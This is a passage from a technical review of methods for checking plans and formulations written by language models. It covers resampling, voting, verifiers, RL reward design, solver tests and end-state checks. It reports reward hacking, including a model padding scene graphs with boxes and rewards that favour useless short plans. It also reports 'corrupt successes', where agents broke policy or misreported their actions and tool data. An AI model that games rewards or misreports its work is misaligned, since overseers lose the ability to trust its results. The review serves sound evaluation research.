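Limiting the number of draws changes only how often the program returns a plan. With at most three draws, it returns nothing 6.4% of the time and a correct plan 46.8% of the time. With ten draws, it almost always returns a plan, but that plan is correct only half the time. The chance that at least one of ten plans is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, but the check does not distinguish correct plans from wrong ones that also pass. Stroebl and colleagues describe the same limitation in programs that sample code until it passes a set of unit tests.

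The formula also requires every plan to come from the same distribution. If the model's prompt includes the error message from a failed attempt, its next plan comes from a different distribution, and the formula no longer applies.

The assumption that is easiest to overlook is that c and v describe a single task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and on those every plan passes and 60% are correct. On the other half, 20% of plans pass and none are correct. Overall, 30% of plans are correct and 60% pass, as before. But on the hard tasks the program keeps drawing until it gets a plan that passes, and that plan is always wrong. Its accuracy is 60% on the easy tasks and zero on the hard ones, or 30% overall, which is no better than returning the first plan every time. A program that drew once per task and gave up if the plan failed would be right in 50% of the cases it answered. (Other mixtures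 of tasks push the accuracy of resampling above 50%.)

A program can avoid the limit by sampling a fixed number of plans and returning the most common one among those that pass the checks. This works well if the correct plans agree with each other and the wrong ones differ, but badly if the model keeps making the same mistake.

### What validation removed on DisasterBench

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measures what a check and a vote each contribute. The audit uses DisasterBench, a benchmark in which a model is given 26 tools and plans analyses for disaster response, such as mapping a flood or assessing damaged buildings. The model only writes the plan, and no tool runs. Each step names a tool and its inputs, which are either fixed values or references to the outputs of earlier steps.

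The audit covers 183 tasks. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference plan that experts have validated. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote candidate plans with several sampling methods, usually making 30 or more requests per task. This produced eleven sets of candidates for the 183 tasks, or 2,013 cases. For each case, Chen and colleagues recorded three things:

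- **Discovery:** whether any candidate was correct.
- **Validation:** whether a correct candidate survived a structural check.
- **Selection:** whether a vote among the surviving candidates chose a correct one.

The structural check requires a plan to be a readable list of steps, use only existing tools and give a value for every required input. Each reference must point to an output that an earlier step declares. The check does not test whether an input's value or type is suitable.

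The outcomes below are totals calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| No candidate was correct | 327 |
| The check removed every correct candidate | 0 |
| A correct candidate survived, but a wrong one won the vote or the tie-break | 289 |
| The vote chose a correct plan | 1,397 |

The check never rejected a correct candidate, but it passed 42,127 of the 45,246 candidates (93%) and changed the selected plan in only 16 of the 2,013 cases. In six of those cases, a correct plan replaced a wrong one. In the other ten, a wrong plan replaced another wrong plan.

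The vote had probably already filtered out most malformed plans, because they seldom agree with each other in large numbers. The check was more useful without a vote. In one set of candidates from Qwen3.5-9B, the first plan was correct on 107 tasks, and the first plan to pass the check was correct on 121. In that set 84% of plans passed, so the formula predicts about 127 (107 divided by 0.84). The actual number may be lower because the tasks with the most malformed plans were also the hardest, as in the example of easy and hard tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, whose plans passed 99% of the time with ordinary sampling, the figures were 118 and 119, as the formula predicts.

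Structural checks reject some plans only because of their notation. In an earlier set of candidates, 27% of the plans from one sampling method failed the check, and removing them before the vote increased the number of tasks it got right by 11. Chen and colleagues then used a program to standardize the notation without changing any planning decisions. Afterward, 3% of the same plans failed, and removing them did not improve the vote's results.

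### How a correct plan loses the vote

In each of the eleven sets, selection chose a wrong plan on 18 to 34 tasks where a correct one was available. In 265 of these 289 cases, a wrong plan got more votes than any correct one, and the other 24 were ties.

Drawing more plans did not solve the problem. In the Qwen3.5-9B set just mentioned, the number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 107 with one plan to 159 with all 34, but the number where voting selected a correct plan stayed between 124 and 129 from four plans onward.

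One task shows how a wrong plan can be chosen. It asks for a high-resolution image and two analyses of that image, one that outlines objects and one that outlines landslides. Both analysis tools should receive the image. In a common wrong plan, the landslide tool receives the object tool's output, a segmentation map that marks which region belongs to which object. This plan passes the check because the landslide tool's input refers to an output that an earlier step declares. GPT-4o-mini wrote this plan in 25 of 32 attempts and the correct one in the other seven. A type check could catch the mistake only if the tools' schemas gave images and segmentation maps different types.

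Exact matching could have exaggerated such losses by rejecting harmless variations. Chen and colleagues therefore examined 60 cases in which a plan scored as wrong had outvoted a correct one. They found real planning errors in 57 cases, where 35 plans used a wrong tool and 22 passed information between steps incorrectly. The other three plans differed only in the order of independent steps. A language model proposed these labels and three people confirmed all of them. Because the reviewers had seen the model's labels, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent labels would be.

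Voting fails on these tasks because the errors are not independent. In two full runs of the procedure with Qwen3.5-9B, a wrong plan outvoted a correct one on the same 25 tasks under ordinary sampling, and on 24 of them the identical wrong plan won both times.

A different prompt can change which mistakes a model repeats. On the task with the landslide tool, another prompt led GPT-4o-mini to write the correct plan 29 times and the wrong one once. Across all tasks, the same prompt raised the number with a correct candidate from 139 to 154. The number where the vote chose correctly rose less, from 121 to 129, and that increase could be due to chance. A method labelled as tree search had produced a correct candidate on 153 tasks, but the version in the audit sampled complete plans independently, as ordinary sampling does, and its advantage over ordinary sampling seems to have come from its prompt.

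### A verifier that overturned correct choices

In 181 cases across nine of the sets, the vote chose a wrong plan although a correct one was among the three most popular. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose among the top three plans to see whether a model that understood the task would do better than counting votes. They gave it the task and the tool specifications, but not the vote counts. It picked a correct plan in 90 of the 181 cases, compared with about 66 for random guessing.

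In ordinary use, however, nobody knows which votes are wrong. When GPT-4o reviewed every case with at least two different valid plans, it fixed the same 90 errors but overturned 175 correct choices, so the number of correct choices fell from 1,141 to 1,056.

The verifier, GPT-4o, did more harm than good because it reviewed many more correct choices than fixable errors. Of the 1,105 cases it reviewed, the vote had been right in 638 and wrong but fixable in 181. GPT-4o fixed half of the fixable errors, about 90, but overturned 27% of the correct choices, about 172. At the same repair rate, it would have had to overturn fewer than one in seven correct choices to do more good than harm.

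Letting the verifier intervene only when the vote was close removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain. The best threshold added four correct choices, but when Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on some runs and tested it on another, there was a net loss of one correct choice. GPT-4o also seems to have favoured longer plans. Its replacement had more steps than the original in 53% of the cases where it overturned a correct plan, compared with 28% of the cases where it replaced a wrong plan with a correct one.

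A stronger verifier might do better, since GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026. Counting votes was still much better than taking the first plan that passed. In one GPT-4o-mini set, the plan chosen by vote was correct on 131 tasks and the first valid plan on 112.

### How a useless plan earns a reward for running

In reinforcement learning, a check affects which plans a model writes later. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several outputs for one task and a program scores them. Training then makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

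Suppose a developer uses this method on the refund request and gives a reward of 1 to a plan that runs and 0 to one that does not. The model writes four plans.

| Plan | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds A31, the right order | 1 | +0.25 |
| Refunds A17, the wrong order | 1 | +0.25 |
| Lists the orders and stops | 1 | +0.25 |
| Sorts the orders by date to find A31, but misspells a field | 0 | −0.75 |

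Training encourages the plan that only lists the orders exactly as much as the plan that issues the correct refund. It discourages the last plan, which is correct except for one word.

Such a reward also favours short plans. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, a plan with one call receives an average reward of 0.9, and a plan with three calls receives 0.73. A model can therefore raise its average reward by doing less, even without any dishonest intent.

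A developer can respond by giving executability a small weight among other rewards or by rewarding structure only when the final answer is right, and researchers have tried both.

### Separate rewards for syntax, logic and following the plan

Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about images by writing programs. For each question, the model writes a plan in words and then Python code to carry it out. The code can call an object detector, a tool that estimates how far away an object is, and a model that answers questions about part of the image. The training questions have no reference answers. Each output instead earns

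R = r_format × (0.1 r_syntax + 0.3 r_logic + 0.2 r_attributes + 0.2 r_spatial + 0.2 r_adherence)

where every r is either 0 or 1. An output in the wrong format earns nothing. The syntax reward requires the code to run without a Python error, with dummy functions in place of the vision tools. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, decides the other rewards. It judges whether the plan makes sense and covers the object properties and spatial relations in the question, and whether the code does what the plan describes.

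Under this formula, a good plan whose code crashes can score 0.9. A useless plan scores 0.3 if its code runs and follows it faithfully but the plan fails the other three tests. A reward for executability alone would rank the useless plan higher. Marsili and Gkixoari gave syntax the lowest weight because language models already write working code well, and logic the highest because it was the largest source of error.

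The logic, attribute and spatial rewards depend only on the written plan, so a model could earn them with a good plan and then write code that does something else. The adherence reward is meant to prevent this by rewarding code that matches the plan. In one training example, the plan called for finding the largest table, but the code never compared the tables' sizes. The code would have run, and only the adherence reward penalized the omission.

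The design replaces reference answers with a judge, so it depends on the judge's accuracy. Gemini-2.5-Flash matched hand-made labels on 87% of 100 outputs, and most of its errors were rewards that were too low. Two smaller open models matched the labels on only 15% and 7%.

After training on 800 questions, the model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.9% on a set of difficult questions about three-dimensional scenes, though this gain is uncertain because the set had only 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on two other benchmarks of spatial reasoning but did not improve on counting, where the logic is simpler. Marsili and Gkioxari give examples of what each reward catches, but they do not report results with individual rewards removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

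### Paying for structure only when the answer is right

In *SpatialThinker*, Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of a model exploiting a reward for structure. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Before answering, the model had to write a scene graph of the picture, with a box around each object. A spatial reward depended on how closely the model's boxes matched boxes people had drawn.

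The table shows how accuracy on held-out questions changed as they added rewards and restrictions.

| Rewards during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Format and correct answer | 74.9% |
| Spatial reward added | 23.7% |
| Reward for the right number of objects and relations also added | 61.7% |
| Spatial reward limited to correct answers, scoring limited to relevant objects | 76.3% |

With the spatial reward, the model filled its scene graphs with boxes, which gave it more chances of matching a reference box by accident, and its answers got much worse. The count reward discouraged this by shrinking as the numbers of objects and relations got further from the reference. If a scene has three relevant objects and the model lists six, it gets no reward for the number of objects.

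In the final version, the model can earn the spatial reward only if its answer is correct. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.5 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, before any reward for its scene graph. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, from its format and the number of objects and relations. Batra and colleagues introduced the correctness condition together with the restriction to relevant objects, so the recovery from 61.7% to 76.3% doesn't show what either change did alone.

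Rewarding structure still improved accuracy once these limits were in place. After training on a cleaner set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 92.8% of held-out questions correctly with the full reward, compared with 87.1% when it was rewarded only for format and correct answers.

The exploited reward was for drawing boxes, which is different from running code. The format reward alone caused no such collapse, since it was already in place when accuracy was 74.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't test executability, but it is analogous because a model can increase a reward for drawing boxes or for running code without getting better at the task.

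A second study comes closer to a tool-consistency check. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches a large collection of tools, writes a plan and makes independent calls in parallel. The plan lists the tools that the agent will use, which calls depend on which, and the order of the calls. A program scores it on four points:

1. The agent has actually found the tools that it lists.
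2. The dependencies match a graph of tool dependencies that language models compiled in advance.
3. The order respects those dependencies.
4. The calls that the agent makes follow the order.

An agent could do well on all four points with a plan that leaves out half the task. If the agent listed only the tool for looking up orders and then called that tool, its plan would be perfectly consistent, but the customer would get no refund. Yue and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the final answer, so an agent that gives a worthless answer gets no reward for consistency.

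They tested the effect of removing parts of the reward on 765 ToolBench tasks and 50 API-Bank tasks.

| Reward | Success on ToolBench | Success on API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% |
| Consistency reward paid whatever the answer | 40.6% | 20% |
| No consistency reward | 44.6% | 18% |
| No reward for format and for following the plan template | 44.2% | 14% |

On ToolBench, rewarding consistency regardless of whether the answer was correct worked worse than not rewarding it at all. Yue and colleagues attribute this to consistent plans that omit necessary tools. The agent also took slightly fewer turns per task when the consistency reward did not depend on a correct answer, which fits that explanation, but they do not report how many of its plans were incomplete. The API-Bank results are too coarse to settle the question, because a single task there accounts for 2 percentage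 points.

As the last row shows, removing format rewards lowered success on both benchmarks. In this system, they seem to have helped the agent more than they led it to neglect the task, which is a reason not to discard them altogether.

How a developer combines the rewards also matters. Yue and colleagues compared their method, which scales each reward separately within a group of attempts, with adding the rewards before scaling. On ToolBench, the agent trained on added rewards scored higher on an intermediate measure, its use of the reference tools (46.5% versus 42.5%), but completed fewer tasks (47.0% versus 49.7%). On API-Bank it completed 14% of tasks, down from 20% before reinforcement learning.

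If a reward depends on the answer, somebody or something has to judge the answer, which brings back the difficulty that made simpler checks attractive. And if every attempt at a hard task fails, none earns the reward, so the model cannot learn from it which attempt came closest, even though hard tasks are where it most needs guidance. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn gave partial credit for sharing a run of actions with a reference plan, which avoids this second problem but requires a known solution.

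### Solvers as a source of reward

In solver-informed reinforcement learning for optimization problems, the model writes a formulation and a program runs it in a solver. The reward may depend on whether the formulation runs, what status the solver reports, or whether the objective value matches a known answer.

The van formulation that left out the rule about bleach would earn the rewards for running and for status, and miss only the reward for the right value. A reward that increased with the objective value would be worse, because it would score the forbidden load higher than the best permitted one.

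A reward for the OPTIMAL status could be least reliable early in training. In the tests by Li and colleagues, that status was a much weaker sign of a right answer for models that wrote few correct programs, and a model early in training may also write few.

Comparing values removes most of these errors but requires a verified answer for every training problem. A wrong formulation that happens to give the right value, like the one with the misread weight limit, would still earn the full reward. Changing the parcels' weights and fees during training would make such a mistake more likely to produce a wrong value, which the comparison would catch if the developer could work out the new answers.

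### Filtering the runs a model learns from

A developer can also use a check to select training examples, as APIGen did. The derivation for resampling applies here. If 30% of a model's plans are correct and 60% pass, then half of the passing plans are correct. If the model trains on these plans and learns to imitate them perfectly, all of its new plans will pass and half will be correct. Repeating the process leaves accuracy at 50%, because the filter has nothing left to remove. Real training won't match these numbers exactly, but a model can learn from an executability filter only the difference between plans that pass and plans that do not.

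*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with a test of the answer. Its agent writes a block of code that calls several tools and passes values between them, instead of making one call at a time. A stronger model, GLM-5.1, produced example runs to train a smaller model. An execution filter discarded runs with malformed code, missing tool calls or unresolved errors. For the evidence filter, a language model then judged each run several times on whether the tools' results supported the final answer, whether the agent had interpreted them correctly, and whether the answer met every condition in the task. Runs were kept only if most verdicts were favourable.

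After both filters, 10,422 runs remained. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real tools, after training on runs filtered in different ways.

| Filters on the training runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.9% |
| Evidence filter only | 18.1% |
| Execution filter only | 21.1% |
| Both filters | 33.3% |

Runs that only had to execute were much less useful than runs that also passed the evidence filter. But the evidence filter alone did no better than the execution filter alone, so the execution filter was still needed. The language model may have overlooked faults in the code that a program detects easily. Leaving out a filter probably also changed the number and length of the training runs, so the quality of the examples may not fully explain the gaps.

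Du and colleagues also had to prevent repairs from changing what the code was meant to do. When a block of code failed, GLM-5.1 could rewrite it, and a program then checked that the new version still dealt with the same resource and the same type of operation. Without this check, the easiest way to fix a failed run might be to replace the failing operation with a different one that works.

The same score can have different effects as a filter and as a reward. Marsili and Gkixoari collected the outputs that had scored at least 0.7 during training and taught a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate them. On their difficult questions about three-dimensional scenes, this model reached 38.3%, compared with 37.9% for the untrained model with the same vision tools and 44.0% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The threshold may have been too low, because a program could reach 0.7 even if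 the judge found its plan illogical. Imitation also gives equal weight to every example that passes the threshold, whereas reinforcement learning favours an output that scored 1 over one that scored 0.7.

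## Which further checks catch a flawed plan that runs?

A check can catch the refund of A17 only if it has information that is missing from the code, the schemas and the preconditions. That information could be the right end state, the shop's written rules, how an answer should change when the data changes, or a second reading of the request.

### Comparing the end state

A final-state test compares the database after the run with one in which A31 has been refunded and nothing else has changed. It catches a plan that refunds A17 instead, as well as one that refunds both orders. But the correct result must be known in advance, so the test suits benchmarks and trial runs better than live customer requests.

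The test also doesn't check how the agent reached the end state. The agent could refund A31 without asking for the confirmation the shop requires, then promise the money within an hour when the policy is five days, and still pass because the database is correct.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged every transcript, with the policy and the reference solution to hand. Four of its questions compare one part of the record with another:

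- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Did the agent do what it said it had done?
- Did the agent report the tools' data accurately?

Two more checks are whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. A run that fails any of the six checks no longer counts as a success.

Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes failed this stricter test. By the benchmark's scoring, the models completed 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts. Without these corrupt successes, the range fell to between 2% and 24%.

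The lower end of the 27–78% range is open to doubt because the judge, GPT-5, could err on any of six questions. If it wrongly failed 5% of clean runs on each question, independently, it would disqualify 26% of them. Errors on that scale could not explain a rate of 78%. Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found a different pattern for each model. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly broke or misreported the policy, while GPT-5's violations were more varied. Some of the faults were in the benchmark, where quirks of the simulated customer had led to accidental successes.

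*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which checks an agent's run without a reference end state. A language model extracts explicit rules from the agent's instructions and the tool schemas, and further model calls score the transcript against those rules. The paper applies AgentPex to 424 runs from τ²-bench.

In one of these runs, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect score from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. It found four remarks that were subjective or too polite, such as a comment that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and four messages that combined a tool call with text for the customer, which the instructions forbid. The agent also had not looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

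Few customers would mind the first two faults. The third could matter, because a cancellation can fail without an error message. However, the requirement to check again came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task, not from the airline's policy. A count of perfect-scoring runs with "at least one violation" is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it counts stray remarks separately from skipped safeguards.

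Neither method is sure to catch the refund of A17. AgentPex tests whether each argument has a basis in the conversation, and A17 does, since the shop's software returned it. Either method would catch the mistake if its language model compared the order dates and found that A31 was the latest, but the model would then be solving the task again.

### Changing the data and solving again

When a model writes a formulation for a solver, a program can solve it again with different numbers and see whether the answer responds sensibly. ReLoop, a system by Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, uses this to look for missing constraints. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, or a demand by 100, and calculates

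r = |z′ − z\*| / |z\*|

where z\* is the best value with the original data and z′ the best value with the changed data. If r is below 5%, ReLoop reports that the constraint is probably missing and asks the model for a repair. It only logs a change of 5% to 30%. If the change is larger, or the problem becomes impossible, it treats the constraint as present. A similar test on costs and revenues looks for terms missing from the objective.

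Suppose the model formulating the van problem had included the rule about bleach but omitted the weight limit. The solver would load P and Q for $160. Cutting the limit from 100 kg to 0.1 kg would change nothing, because no constraint uses that number, so r would be 0. In the correct formulation, the same cut would reduce the value from $120 to $0, so r would be 1.

ReLoop would probably miss the mistake in the original example, the forgotten rule that bleach must not travel with food, because that rule contains no number to vary. The language model that wrote the formulation also lists the constraints for ReLoop to test, so ReLoop never tests a rule that the model overlooks both times.

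Lian and colleagues tested ReLoop on 190 problems about retail stock, each with many constraints that affect one another. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs returned a feasible solution for 173 of the problems (91.1%) but the right value for only one (0.5%). Accepting values within 1% of the right one raises the correct share to only 3.7%.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), quotes these figures correctly, but it credits the changed-data tests with raising Claude Opus's correctness from 22.6% to 31.1%, a claim the original paper does not support. The next table shows Claude Opus 4.6's share of correct answers as Lian and colleagues added each part of the system.

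| Parts in use | Retail problems | MAMO-ComplexLP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| Prompt that sets out four stages of work | 31.1% | 73.9% |
| Recovery from failed runs added | 31.1% | 75.4% |
| Changed-data tests added | 31.1% | 79.8% |

On the retail problems, the whole gain came from a prompt that has the model understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and then check it for omissions. The changed-data tests did not raise this score, but they helped on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 problems with shorter descriptions, where they led to 11 wrong answers being corrected and 2 correct answers becoming wrong.

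The difference seems to depend on the kind of mistake. A single missing constraint leaves one number with no effect on the answer, which the test can detect. In the retail problems, the models often formulated a different but coherent problem, whose answer changed plausibly when the data changed. With all of ReLoop in use, every one of Claude's programs returned a feasible solution, but more than two thirds were still wrong.

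One of ReLoop's safeguards may also limit what it can repair. The safeguard undoes any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%, in case the repair has damaged a good formulation. Restoring the rule about bleach would lower the van's value from $140 to $120, or by 14%, so the safeguard would undo a correct repair.

### Tests that cannot accuse a correct formulation

The 5% threshold can also cause false alarms. Suppose the van problem also limits the warehouse to releasing 500,000 kg a day. Multiplying this limit by 0.001 gives 500 kg, which is still more than the three parcels weigh. The best value stays at $120, so ReLoop reports the constraint as missing even though it is there.

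Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that no choice of threshold solves this. For any threshold above zero, there are correct formulations that the test will always flag, and with a threshold of zero it never flags anything. Their own tests, published in July 2026, use no such threshold. Each number in the description has a stated role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and optimization theory says how any correct formulation must respond when that number changes. For example:

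- Raising a capacity cannot make the best result worse.
- If the task is only to minimise costs, removing every requirement must bring the cost to zero.
- Making an activity prohibitively expensive must give the same result as removing it, provided the problem can be solved without it.
- Swapping all the data of two interchangeable items must leave the best value unchanged.

Suppose the model writes the van's 100 kg weight limit as a minimum instead of a maximum, but includes the rule about bleach. The solver loads P and Q, which weigh 110 kg, for $160. If the limit rises to 160 kg, no permitted load is heavy enough and the problem has no solution. A higher weight limit should never make the result worse, so the formulation must be faulty.

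Li and Hai tried the tests on 326 correct formulations and flagged none, while a version of ReLoop's threshold rules flagged 54.9% of them. Li and Hai then made 6,947 faulty copies, each with one deliberate error. The table shows how many of these copies the tests detected for some of the errors, first with a reference formulation and then without one.

| Error | Detected with a reference | Detected without |
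|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint the wrong way round | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |

The tests detect 0% of missing constraints because they can't prove that a constraint is missing without a reference that includes it, and a user with a new problem has no such reference. They also can't detect an extra constraint that never affects the answer on the test data, or an objective that has been multiplied by two. The doubled objective is harmless because the best decisions stay the same.

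These tests can catch errors even when the objective value is correct. Of the faulty copies with errors that the tests could in principle detect, 1,321 returned the right value on the original data. With a reference for the structure, the tests caught 40.4% of these, while a comparison with a known answer would have caught none.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that each number's role is right. In practice, a language model has to extract the roles from the description, and it makes mistakes. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had the right value. Li and Hai examined these and found a real fault in about 23%. In the rest, the language model had assigned a number the wrong role or grouped the data wrongly. Skipping tests where the assigned role contradicted the formulation reduced the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong formulations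 caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

### Comparing the mathematics with the code

Language models often write a formulation twice, first as mathematics and then as code. ORSMT, a system by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, tests whether the two versions state the same problem. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The comparison asks:

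1. Is there a decision that the mathematics allows and the code forbids?
2. Is there one that the code allows and the mathematics forbids?
3. Do the two versions rank any pair of permitted decisions differently?

If both versions have solutions and all three answers are no, the versions are equivalent for the given data. A yes answer comes with a concrete example. Testing whether two PDDL files are equivalent serves a similar purpose, but in that test one of the files is known to be correct.

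Zhang and colleagues collected 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5 on 3,034 problems. ORSMT proved the mathematics and code equivalent in 7,867 outputs and different in 1,905. Most of the others lacked usable code or mathematics. ReLoop returned a result for 1,897 of the 1,905 outputs that differed and flagged only 181 of them (9.5%).

One pair that passed ReLoop was for a problem about how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. The mathematics requires at least as many planes as boats, but the code requires at least as many boats as planes. Both have a best value of 623, which matches the reference answer, because an optimal plan makes 89 trains and nothing else, and so satisfies both rules. ORSMT found the discrepancy by producing a plan with one plane and no boats, which the mathematics allows and the code forbids.

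ReLoop flagged only 0.4% of the equivalent pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study, far below the 54.9% that Li and Hai report. The two rates probably measure different things. Li and Hai rebuilt only ReLoop's threshold rules and applied them to formulations known to be correct. Zhang and colleagues used ReLoop's own verdicts, and compared mathematics with code instead of testing either against the request.

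Agreement between the two versions is limited evidence that either is right. Before repair, 4,588 of the 7,867 matching outputs (58%) had a correct answer. ORSMT then repaired the outputs, often by generating new code from the mathematics, and raised the number of matches to 16,053, of which 7,308 (46%) had a correct answer. The repairs produced many more correct answers, but they also turned many failed outputs into wrong ones whose two versions matched, so a match became a weaker sign of a right answer.

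In one problem, a company had to buy tour packages at the lowest cost while meeting two minimum quality levels. Both the mathematical model and the code left out the quality levels, so the cheapest plan was to buy nothing. Making the model and the code agree didn't change this result. The cost rose to the correct 16,300 only after a comparison with the original description restored the missing requirements. ORSMT can test such requirements, but only after they are translated from ordinary language into logic.

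### A second reading of the request

A language model can check a plan against the request. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) has a model judge the structure of a formulation and then its solution. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 87% of the pairs that ORSMT had proved different, but also 58% of those proved equivalent. Some of these equivalent pairs were rightly flagged, since an equivalent pair can still misstate the request. But even if every equivalent pair with a wrong answer was flagged, at least 1,297 of the flagged pairs had the right answer. In one case, the model reported an alternative with the same cost, 34, but the costs it listed added up to 37.

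Revising outputs on this advice still raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 39%, although it made 511 correct answers wrong. By contrast, the verifier on DisasterBench did more harm than good because it overturned correct choices. One reason may be that most of the original answers here were wrong, so revision had more chances to fix an answer than to spoil one.

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) makes the second reading easier by asking about concrete numbers. For each constraint, the solver finds one set of values that satisfies it with room to spare, one that just satisfies it and one that violates it. A language model then reads the original description and says whether each set is allowed. If the model's answer differs from the formulation's, the formulation loses points. In other questions, one or all of the values in the solver's best answer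 are hidden, and the model has to work them out.

In a problem about storing timber, for instance, the formulation mistakenly divided a storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, which gave a limit of 20, so it rejected a stock of 21. A model that reads the description can easily check that a stock of 21 fits.

VeriSimpl could also catch the missing rule in the van example. Only the food and the bleach together weigh exactly 100 kg, so the solver would have to offer them as the load that just meets the weight limit. A reader who remembers the dispatcher's rule would reject that load. With other weights, this combination might never come up, because VeriSimpl builds its questions from constraints already in the formulation.

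Abdul Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to ten formulations per problem and kept the one with the best score. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 65.5%. Formulations that passed every question were correct 91.5% of the time on average, but only 34% of the correct formulations passed every question. With DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, formulations that passed every question were correct 78.5% of the time, not far above its overall accuracy of 72.8%. Some of these averages are based on very few cases. On the smallest benchmark, R1's figures correspond to three formulations that passed, one of which was wrong.

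Most of the wrong formulations that passed did so because the writer and the reader misread the problem in the same way. In a problem about work shifts, the formulation used the wrong meaning of "start time", and the model answering the questions assumed the same meaning. In another, both left out certain costs when calculating a profit. In the van example, a reader who also overlooks the rule about bleach will say that the food and the bleach can travel together, and the formulation will pass.

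Asking more questions won't catch a misreading that the reader shares. Suppose 30 of 100 formulations are wrong and 12 of the 30 contain such a misreading. Even if the questions catch the other 18 and never reject a correct formulation, 82 will pass and only 70 of those will be correct. Precision can't exceed about 85% unless the reader is replaced by one that makes different mistakes. A different language model may help, but models from different companies can share mistakes, as they did in the audit by Wang, Song and colleagues.

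*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reader with a small neural network trained to check plans made of tool calls. The network treats the plan as a graph in which each tool call is a node and each link shows which call comes next. It estimates how plausible the whole plan is, how likely each tool is to be wrong, and how likely each link is to skip a necessary step. If the plan's overall plausibility score is low, a language model may replace or insert tools, but only at the points the network marked as risky.

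The training data suit the problem well because every flawed plan in them would pass a type check. Hao and colleagues damaged correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one or removing a step, then kept only the damaged plans in which each tool could still accept the previous tool's output.

The table shows how many of GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan after one round of correction with different kinds of feedback.

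| Feedback | Hugging Face tools | Multimedia | Daily life | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o reviews its own plan | 31.2% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Check that tools fit together | 34.8% | 51.6% | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained network | 43.8% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 42.8% |

GPT-4o's review of its own plans made them worse on all four sets. Checking whether tools fit together helped substantially only on UltraTool, where the network did barely better than that check. On the other three sets, the network added 6 to 10 percentage points.

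The network needs reference plans to learn from, and Hao and colleagues had 3,000 for each set of tools. It evaluates which tools a plan uses and how they connect, which gives no basis for choosing between a plan that refunds A31 and one that refunds A17, since both list the orders and then refund one. A misreading of the request can also pass this check. The network uses how well each tool matches the planner's own description of the step, and if the planner has misread the request, the two may match perfectly.

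### Checking results during the run

Some faults appear only when a tool returns its result. A program can compare that result with an expectation recorded before the call, as the agent that simulated a video game did with each new screen. A simple version of this check is to look up a reservation after cancelling it, as AgentPex required.

An expectation derived from the plan would confirm the refund of A17. A17 would fail a check based on the request, which is that the refunded order must be the most recent one over $50. For a refund or any other step that is hard to undo, checking the arguments just before the call is more useful than checking the response.

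*Outcome Monitors* similarly sets rules on what a tool may return. For example, a rule that a narrower search should return fewer people would have raised an alarm when the search for vice presidents ignored the company size. The rule would need a second search for comparison, much as ReLoop needs a second run of the solver. It could also raise a false alarm if everyone in the database worked at a company of that size.

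Such rules catch results that contradict known information. A monitor could have detected that half of the revenue table was missing only if it had been given the expected number of rows. A rule could check that the amount in the refund tool's response equals the order's total, but the refund of A17 would pass that check.

### What each check needs

The table compares the checks by what a developer has to supply. The examples of missed faults assume that each check is used alone.

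| Check | What it needs | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state test | The right end state for each task | The refund of A17 | A false promise to the customer |
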